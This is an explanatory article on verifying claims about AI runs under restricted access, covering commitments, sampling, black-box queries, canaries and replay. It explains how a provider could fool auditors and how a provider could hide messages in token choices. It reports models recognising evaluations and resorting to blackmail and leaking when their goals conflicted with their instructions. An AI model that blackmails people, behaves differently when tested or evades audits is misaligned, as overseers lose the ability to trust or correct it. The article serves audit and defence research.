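# Verifying AI systems under restricted access: what auditors can and cannot show about a run

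## What does an auditor need to verify, and why is access restricted?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a set of criteria. Auditors test compliance with a law, certify a product, or check a developer's claim about its own system. Checking a developer's claim is harder than it sounds because the developer usually controls the evidence. Companies that build the most capable models keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the training data and most of the records on their own machines, and they decide how much outsiders see.

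Access and verification are different. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines access as the ability to interact with a system and obtain information about it, and verification as the ability to check claims about it. A developer can grant extensive access and still leave its claims uncheckable, for instance by handing over a long report whose numbers no outsider can trace to their source. Claims can also be verified with little access, since a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

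The *provider* holds the system and makes claims about it, and the *auditor* is the outside party that checks them. A *run* is one bounded execution of the system, such as an evaluation, an agent's work on a task, a served request or a training job. A *verification mode* is a way of checking a claim about a run. Each mode is defined by what the auditor may see and whom the auditor must trust.

### One claim, four questions

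In a hypothetical case, a provider announces that its unreleased model refused 998 of 1,000 dangerous requests in an internal evaluation on 3 March. The provider will not release the weights or the transcripts. What would an auditor have to find out before repeating that number?

One thing an auditor needs to verify is the run's *identity*, meaning which model, code and settings produced it. The model that answered on 3 March may have been a different version of the one the provider plans to sell, with heavier safety training, or the same model behind a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that providers have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that customers find most useful. They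 suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would distinguish it from others without disclosing anything about its design. But until something ties the ID to the model's weights, the auditor has to trust the provider to report it correctly.

*Accuracy* is whether the record matches what happened. Someone may have edited the transcripts, or the grader may have made an honest mistake, such as counting a polite partial answer as a refusal, which would make the refusal count wrong.

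The auditor also needs to verify *completeness*, which means that the provider left nothing relevant out of the record and did no relevant work elsewhere. A provider could run the evaluation five times and report only the best result, or start with 1,200 requests and discard 200 as badly worded, and every transcript the auditor sees could still be genuine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. Even at the second level, which takes months and includes internal documents and staff interviews, auditors can catch cherry-picked results in the areas they examine but cannot detect undisclosed training runs or systems that the company never mentioned.

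Finally, the auditor needs to verify *generality*, which is whether the finding holds for inputs and times that nobody checked. The 1,000 requests may all have been blunt and in English, and the provider may have updated the model on 4 March. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system's behaviour in general without added assumptions about how the system works.

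Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if the auditor proves that the weights intended for release produced the answers, the provider could have deleted the forty worst transcripts. If the auditor sat in the room and watched all 1,000 answers appear on a screen, the record is accurate, but the auditor may not know which model was on the machine or whether a worse run took place the day before. Even a complete and accurate record of a correctly identified model covers only 1,000 requests on one day. Conversely, if the public later finds that the released model refuses nearly everything, that is reassuring about the model but does not show that the evaluation of 3 March went as described.

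### Why providers withhold the evidence

Some reasons for secrecy concern the auditor, and others concern the public who will read the auditor's report. A confidentiality agreement can address concerns about the auditor, but keeping information from the public calls for redacting the report.

Theft of the weights is mostly a concern about the auditor, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and each additional person or machine with access could leak them. Data that look harmless are also a concern. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out parts of its architecture, such as the size of its internal layers.

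Developers restrict access partly to protect trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival would therefore gain a good deal from learning the details of a developer's algorithms. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally pass these details from one to another, and a published report that included them would reveal them to all developers.

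An auditor may see evidence that is withheld from the public, which must then rely on the auditor's account of it. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He still thought the trade-off was right, because the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go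 faster.

Training sets and user logs also contain information about real people, and privacy law can forbid sharing it privately with an auditor as well as publishing it. Dangerous content is mainly a reason to restrict public access. The two transcripts in which the invented model complied might contain usable instructions for a weapon, which is a decent reason to keep them off the internet but a weak reason to withhold them from a vetted specialist.

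Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the provider. If the questions pass through the provider's servers, the provider can log them and train the next model on them, and a good score is then little evidence of ability. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark and not on the fully held-out set.

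Some reasons for restricting access are less respectable. The same authors observe that secrecy about training data can also shield a provider from copyright claims. An auditor can rarely tell from outside why a provider refused access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. It is also unclear how much auditors add to the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

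### What "access" can mean

Reports on audits often say that the auditor "had access" to a model, but this could describe almost any level of access. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues added a category for information about the system's surroundings.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
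| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Put new dangerous requests to the model and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the internals, such as next-word probabilities or some activations (the intermediate values a model computes) | See how close the model came to complying when it refused |
| White-box | The full system, including weights, with the ability to train it further | Train the model on a few harmful examples and see whether it still refuses |
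| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Read the 1,000 transcripts and the grading rules |

A provider can also let auditors run any analysis they like on a model without letting them copy its weights, an arrangement the same paper calls *de facto* white-box access.

The terms for access mean different things in different fields. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write for investigators who arrive after an incident. Their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions but cannot see inside the model. Casper and colleagues would classify most of that as outside-the-box access, so readers learn little from an audit report that describes its access only as "grey-box".

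How much access auditors need is disputed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, hold that black-box access should be the minimum and that full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Their main argument is that a response to the auditor's own query is definitely the system's behaviour, whereas documents and code are less conclusive evidence of how it behaves. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that queries can show that a failure exists but can hardly show that none does. Neither argument fully addresses the 3 March claim, because new queries, and even the weights, are evidence about the model as it is now. The evidence of what happened in a particular run on a particular day is in the records, so the auditor needs outside-the-box access to them or some substitute for it. Attributing a response to the system, as Cen and Alur do,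 also requires knowing which model is answering.

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 taxonomy treats model access, information about the model, and time as separate dimensions. Model access runs from black-box to white-box, as above. Information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, the minimal level is a bare assertion about the results, which is all the invented provider has offered, and full transcripts come only at the comprehensive level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

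The authors combine the dimensions into three access levels, from AL1 (black-box access with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). When they wrote, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They also warn that more access on one dimension does not make up for less on another. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

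### Fixing a record without showing it

An auditor who cannot see the transcripts can still stop the provider from changing them later without being detected. The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different files with the same string.

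Suppose that on 3 March the provider sends the auditor a hash of its evaluation log. The hash is a *commitment*, which fixes the contents of the log without revealing them. If the provider produces the log in June, the auditor hashes it and compares the result with the hash received in March. But if the log were a single word, either "refused" or "complied", the auditor could hash both words and see which one matched. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number to the log before hashing it, and discloses the number with the log.

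A single hash of the whole log forces an all-or-nothing choice, since the auditor needs the entire file to recompute it. A *Merkle tree* gets round this. With four transcripts, T1 to T4, and a hash function H, the provider computes:

- h1 = H(T1), h2 = H(T2), h3 = H(T3), h4 = H(T4)
- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

The provider sends only the root. When the auditor later asks for T3, the provider sends it with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes T3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and checks that the result equals the root. The other three transcripts stay hidden, and each has its own random number so that the auditor can't guess its contents from the hashes. For 1,000 transcripts, the provider supplies only about ten extra hashes with each one it opens, because ten doublings make 1,024.

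A *digital signature* shows who made the record. The provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the root along with a note that reads "3 March, 1,000 transcripts". Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have made it, so the provider cannot easily disown the record afterwards. However, the provider can also sign invented transcripts, and nobody else can confirm the date unless somebody outside the provider received the root that day.

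The same tools work on models. A hash of the weight file would make a good version ID of the kind Bucknall and colleagues have in mind, because it changes whenever the weights do. Somebody must still show that the machine loaded that file on 3 March. This is one purpose of hardware enclaves, which are isolated regions of a processor that can sign a statement of what they loaded.

### How many transcripts to open

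Once the provider has committed to the 1,000 transcripts, the auditor can ask to see some of them. Let *f* be the share of faulty items, where a fault might be a transcript marked as a refusal in which the model in fact complied. One random pick misses the faults with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

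1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 0.01 and *k* = 300, the chance of missing every fault is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So if all 300 transcripts are sound, the auditor can exclude a fault rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, meaning that a set with a higher fault rate would produce a sample with no faults less than one time in twenty.

Even a 1% fault rate would matter for the 3 March claim, because 1% of 1,000 transcripts is ten. If ten refusals were mislabelled, the model would have complied 12 times instead of the reported 2, and a clean sample could still miss nearly that many. The formula slightly understates the chance of detection for so small a set, because the auditor never draws the same transcript twice. If ten transcripts are faulty, a sample of 300 includes at least one of them about 97% of the time. But if the provider doctored exactly one transcript, a sample of 300 has a 30%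 chance of including it, and the auditor would have to open 950 to reach 95%.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. In the calculation above, the auditor presumes that more than 1% of the record is faulty and needs evidence to reject that presumption. An auditor who instead presumed that the record was sound could open five transcripts, find nothing wrong and keep the presumption, having learned very little.

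The arithmetic depends on two conditions. The auditor must choose the items at random, because the provider would pick sound ones. The provider must also have fixed the set beforehand, or it could write a clean version of any item the auditor requests. The Merkle root commits the provider to the set, provided that the auditor receives the root before the provider learns which items the auditor chose.

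A sample can also reveal only the faults that the auditor can recognise. Any reader can spot a mislabelled refusal, but a well-made forgery looks like any other transcript until the auditor has something to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among their safeguards against selective disclosure, alongside an accounting of the computing power that the company used. Of the two, only the accounting might expose a second evaluation on 2 March, because a sample drawn from the committed 1,000 cannot contain a run that the provider left out of the tree.

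## What can an auditor learn by querying the system?

An auditor who sees none of the provider's records may still have black-box access, which means they can send the system questions and read the answers. The auditor then does not have to trust the provider's transcripts. In the invented case of 3 March, the auditor could send the model 1,000 new dangerous requests and count the refusals.

By counting refusals, an auditor can estimate how often the system that answered refuses requests of the kind the auditor chose. If the auditor draws requests at random from a defined population, the sampling rule for transcripts also applies to the answers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying high-risk AI with statistical tools that put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without access to its internals. Such a limit applies only to the population sampled, and there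 is no complete list of what people will ask a chatbot to sample from.

An audit's result can depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tested AI tools for regulated firms, one open-weights model scored 0.927 across all tasks but 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of checking whether a statement adds up and finding the discrepancy. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors who each tested the same language model with their own set of online comments. Each auditor estimated the difference between the rates at which the model flagged comments about two demographic groups as toxic, which can range from −1 to 1. When the auditors' sets were similar in make-up, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the sets differed most, the estimates spanned 1.81, and many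 auditors misidentified the group the model was biased against.

The result also applies only to the system that answered. A filter in front of the model may have produced the refusals, and an auditor with only black-box access cannot test the filter and the model separately. The system can change during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Identifying the model behind an interface requires other tests, which compare its answers with those of a known copy.

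### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. One of their reasons is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but a service that handles ten million requests a day would give such help about ten times a day.

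Backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are even harder to find. The trigger can be an odd phrase that an attacker can use at any time but a tester is very unlikely to type by chance.

An auditor with the weights can search for bad inputs more systematically, by calculating which changes to an input would bring the model closer to failure. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. This shows how useful weights are, but also that an auditor without a closed model's weights can get some of the benefit by using an open model as a stand-in.

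Their other main complaint is that queries reveal little about causes. The explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. Methods based on varying the input and comparing the outputs often misidentify what drove a decision. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor could check whether anything in the model's intermediate values distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

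These arguments are strongest for claims about the worst case. They are weaker for claims about a rate, such as 998 refusals in 1,000, because random queries are a reasonable way to estimate a rate if the auditor is querying the right model. Access to the weights does not yet provide guarantees either, since Casper and colleagues themselves describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

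Cen and Alur, who treat black-box access as the minimum, accept that it cannot show some things, such as the developer's intentions. But they point out that the same training data or training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who knows how a model was made still has to test it. This is a good reason not to accept documents in place of queries, but it doesn't justify refusing auditors the weights, because an auditor who has the weights can also run the queries.

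Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", whereas human recruiters being audited could misreport whom they would hire. This guarantee depends on the provider treating the auditor like any other user, because a provider can change the model's answers before the auditor sees them. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the concerns that their work leaves open.

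*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that understanding a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether to deploy it. If someone can check the outputs independently, that understanding isn't needed, much as societies authorise surgeons to practise without a theory of how they think. Even a well-understood system may have nobody monitoring it or able to withdraw it. The paper also cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazard information could be detected inside a model and how well the model acted on it in its output.

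The argument works for outputs that people can check one at a time. It does not help an auditor show that a model has no hidden trigger, since there is no output to check until someone finds the trigger. *The Open-Box Fallacy* also concedes that inspecting the internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and it calls behavioural tests necessary but not sufficient. It disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than its title suggests, since they want auditors to have more evidence and the paper objects to making one kind of evidence the condition for deployment.

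Much of this dispute depends on which claim the auditor is checking. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability and to bound its bias or robustness. They do not consider such tests sufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it. Internal access can help with these claims. In one experiment the paper cites, simple classifiers applied to a model's intermediate values caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even so, Seth and Sankarapu do not think methods for inspecting a model's internals are mature enough to settle these claims on their own.

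### When the provider recognises the audit

Queries are also less informative if the provider knows which ones come from the auditor. A Reuters investigation, carried in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), reports that Japanese regulators were upset in 2025 about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents, Meta realised that the regulators were testing it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from both the library and the platforms.

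A later memo reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Blaze Media, in *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*, that staff check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platform. He has a point, since the deleted advertisements were gone and the search results were accurate. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge the whole platform. Once Meta had removed scams from those specific searches, the results were no longer good evidence about scams that other keywords would have found.

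A provider can do the same with an AI model by correcting its answers to the auditor's questions without changing the model. Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of corrections needed. In their setting, a model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and an auditor compares two groups. The *demographic parity gap*, *d*, is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other. The model passes if the absolute value of *d* is at most a tolerance, ε.

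Changing one answer in a group of *n* people changes that group's share by 1/*n*. The provider gets the most from each change in the smaller group, whose size is *n*_min, so the number of changes it needs is at least

(|*d*| − ε) × *n*_min, rounded up.

Suppose an auditor asks about 200 men and 200 women and tolerates a gap of 0.10 in approval rates. The model approves 120 men (60%) and 98 women (49%), a gap of 0.11, so it should fail. The provider can make it pass by approving two more women, which raises their approval rate to 50%. Cheating is even easier when the groups are unbalanced. If only 40 of the 400 people were women, changing one answer would be enough to hide the same excess of 0.01.

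To catch such changes, the auditor can include *canaries*, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the reply to a canary differs from the known answer, the auditor has detected manipulation. Let *n* be the number of questions, *m* the number of changed answers, *k* the number of canaries, and *q* the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

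1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, this probability is about 2%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 canaries, more than the number of questions in the audit.

The known answers can come from crowd workers or from the provider's own public service. Answers from the public service seem safer, because a mismatch with crowd workers' answers might only mean that the model made a mistake.

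### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. It relies on *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without revealing which item. The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
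2. The provider answers all of them, stores the answers in a grid, and sends the auditor a commitment to the grid.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the questions at random and adds a few canaries.
4. The auditor retrieves those answers privately, checks that they come from the committed grid, and calculates the gap.

An auditor might use private retrieval to get an answer from the third column of a four-column grid. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number separately, so that the provider cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. The encryption still allows the provider to do arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them. The provider multiplies each column by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The columns multiplied by 0 add nothing to the sum, so the result is an encrypted copy of the third column, which the auditor decrypts. Because the provider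 does the same work on every column, it cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.

The retrieval is fast. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, it took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one. The provider does not have to change its model, but it must answer all the candidate questions.

In the loan example, suppose half of the 2,000 candidates are men and half are women, and the gap is again 0.11. Reducing it to 0.10 now takes ten changes instead of two. But ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so a canary is no more likely to catch the provider. The advantage comes from choosing the questions at random, because the 400 chosen may show a larger gap than the full set. To pass reliably, a provider therefore has to reduce the gap in the full set to well below 0.10.

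The paper's formula for a safe margin is √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*_min), where δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. For a 5% risk and 200 people in each group, the margin is about 0.21. That exceeds the whole tolerance of 0.10, so the provider can do no better than remove the gap completely. This takes 110 changes, or 5.5% of the answers. Five canaries would then detect the manipulation about 20% of the time instead of 2%. The formula gives enough changes to pass, but a provider could probably pass reliably with fewer. A provider that accepted roughly even odds of passing could make only the ten changes, and the canaries would still have a 2% chance of detecting them.

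Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to models trained on three datasets, covering credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and would miss a canary with probability 0.8. The table gives the calculated chance of detection with 50 canaries for four of their seven comparisons.

| Dataset and groups compared | Original gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
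|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Where the chance of detection is small, hiding the questions roughly doubles it because of how much the provider cheats in each case. In all seven comparisons, the number of changes calculated for the hidden questions would remove the whole gap, while the provider in the ordinary audit removes only half of it. The HateDay figures stay low because the original gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates. These percentages were calculated with the detection formula, not measured by trying to catch a cheating provider.

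The protocol also assumes that a regulator can compel the provider to take part and that the candidate questions resemble real use. The provider knows all the candidates, so it could answer them all with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Godinot and colleagues note that a provider could instead run its model on encrypted questions it cannot read, which would remove the need for a shared list, but they consider this too slow and cumbersome for now.

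### Getting answers from a second source

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, shows that an auditor who relies on a single interface and has no other source cannot detect a manipulation that makes the interface pass. Suppose that a provider runs an unfair model for its users and a fair one for the auditor. The auditor receives the same answers that an honest provider running the fair model would send, so asking more questions only measures the substitute more precisely. The paper also derives a rate of manipulation beyond which the auditor cannot detect it, however many queries it makes.

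The proposed remedy is to compare the audit interface with a source that the provider does not control or cannot adapt to the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see. Researchers who compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections found significant discrepancies. Canaries work on the same principle, so the auditor also needs true answers from somewhere other than the audit interface.

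The two sources may not use exactly the same data. A recruitment tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, for example, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names and estimate how often wrong guesses would make the two sources disagree if the provider were honest. Significantly more disagreement than that suggests manipulation.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with a simple model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted a high income for women at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% that the auditor required. Changing 32% of the negative predictions for women was enough to raise the audit interface's ratio above that threshold. The auditor guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to compare the two sources had a 70%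 chance of detecting the manipulation, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. The researchers simulated both interfaces, so the result does not show how well the method would work against a real company.

The auditor must estimate the error rate of the guesses independently, because a provider that supplied it could overstate it and pass off the changed answers as bad guesses. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public website, so the paper suggests changing internet addresses and imitating normal users. These methods can't help check the claim of 3 March, because an unreleased model has no public website to compare against.

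Auditors can also blend in by having many organisations ask the questions. Biswas and colleagues consider hospitals, employers and civil-society groups that each query a model with their own cases and share only the counts. They assume the provider cannot tell these queries from ordinary ones. Adding up the counts also corrects for differences between the auditors' samples. But some participants may be working for the provider. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two more who sent invented counts were enough to make an unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting the counts in rounds and giving less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent with its earlier ones. Against an attacker that adapts its reports, this cut the error by up to 78% on average.

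### When the model recognises the test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may recognise a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes a 2025 study in which Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and humans scored 0.92. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail and leaking information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. These models also distinguished between tests and deployment.

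A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it does, its refusal rate in the test is a poor guide to its refusal rate in use, even when the auditor has drawn the questions at random and the provider has changed nothing. Retrieving the answers privately does not solve this, because the model still processes every candidate question. Questions taken from real use should be harder to recognise as a test, although a model may still recognise one from 1,000 dangerous requests in a row.

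## Can replaying recorded inputs show which model produced an output?

New queries test how a model behaves now, but an auditor can check a past run by *replay*, which means running the recorded inputs again and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. For the 3 March case, the auditor would run the 1,000 recorded requests through a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the claimed model and the code that serves it. If the copy gave the same outputs, that would be strong evidence that the claimed model produced the recorded ones.

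Replay works best when the same input always gives the same output and the auditor has a copy of the system. Commercial language models usually meet neither condition.

### Replay on ordinary servers

Ordinary software is easier to replay. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, consider a company that runs a wiki on a rented server and wants to know whether the server is running the wiki's code. A device on the company's own network records every request and response. The server's operator supplies logs, which the company does not trust. The company's verifier runs the code again on the recorded requests and accepts the recorded responses only if the rerun reproduces all of them.

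The verifier saves work by grouping requests that follow the same path through the code and running their shared steps once. In tests on several web applications, it was 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than re-running each request separately, and it added about 10% to the server's work.

Replaying recorded inputs requires an accurate record of requests and responses from someone other than the provider. Nobody outside the provider kept such a record on 3 March, so the auditor would be replaying the provider's own record.

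The verifier also needs to know what each request read from the database, because a wiki page, for example, depends on what people wrote on it earlier. The operator could log those values, but Tan and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could then forge both the value and the response. If the operator logged a false deadline and sent users a page showing it, the replay would produce the same page and the verifier would approve it. Tan and colleagues' verifier instead uses the most recent logged write to work out what each request should have read. It also checks the logged writes against the ones the code makes during replay.

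### Why language models rarely repeat themselves

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. The choice is usually partly random, but the random numbers come from a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. With *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so there is no randomness.

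Even greedy decoding does not reliably produce the same output from the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00 both times, and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on how the software divides up the work. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

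The order often changes because of *batching*. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number in a batch depends on traffic. The software chooses different low-level routines, called kernels, for different batch sizes. Fixing the seed does not prevent these changes. *The Token Not Taken*, a 2026 paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens and that numerical differences must be handled separately.

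*BlockLock* (2026) compared outputs in 1,316 test conditions on single GPUs. Under standard batching, only 52.59% of the compared outputs were identical, and fixing the batch shape raised this to 100%. Outputs could vary even when a request was processed alone. On one Nvidia H100, Qwen3-8B gave different greedy outputs to the same prompt until the experimenters disabled some routines.

### How exact replay can be

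One remedy is to change the server so that the batch no longer affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels that do this, and got 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B. Estimates of how much such kernels slow the server differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version cut the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the loss to about 34%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates the loss at about 20%. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

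*LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the server keeps the fast kernels but releases tokens only after recomputing them in a consistent order to check them.

Batch invariance does not remove every difference. A model processes a text it already has in one pass, called *prefill*, but generates new text one token at a time, called *decode*. The two should give the same logits, but they often use different kernels, so their results can differ. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program. With Llama 3.1 8B, all 784 comparisons matched bit for bit. With Gemma 3 4B and the same type of kernel, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches matched, and 5 of 384 between prefill and decode.

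The prefill result matters for audits because an auditor would rather check a finished answer in one pass than regenerate it token by token. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also proved by computer that, under stated assumptions, its scheduling and selected kernels do not affect the logits. Vosti is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

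Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite approach of leaving the server alone and recording how it did the calculation. Using unmodified software, Cankaya got identical results to the last bit whenever the following stayed fixed:

- the type of GPU
- the software versions and kernels
- the number format of the weights
- the way the model was split across GPUs
- the batch size

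The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, and neither did which physical card of a given type did the work. Most of the conditions that did matter stay the same while a server is running, so the provider would only have to add the batch size to its log, one whole number for each pass through the model.

Cankaya found real randomness only in some kernels for compressed models, where parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish. This may also explain why single requests varied in the *BlockLock* experiment, but the experiment did not establish which operation was responsible.

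The auditor does not need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. Most tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but one covered a full pass through it. Because rounding errors depend on the hardware and software, an exact match also supports the provider's account of its equipment.

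Exact replay is valuable because any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some freedom to alter the output. If the auditor accepts either of two nearly tied tokens, the provider can hide a message in its choices or blame rounding for a change to its software. Statistical checks can limit how much a provider hides but cannot reduce it to zero.

Exact replay also requires code that closely matches the code used in the original run. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each produce the same results every time and still differ from each other. Getting identical results on different hardware is harder still. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieves this on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but only for a model's linear layers.

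### Comparing the text alone

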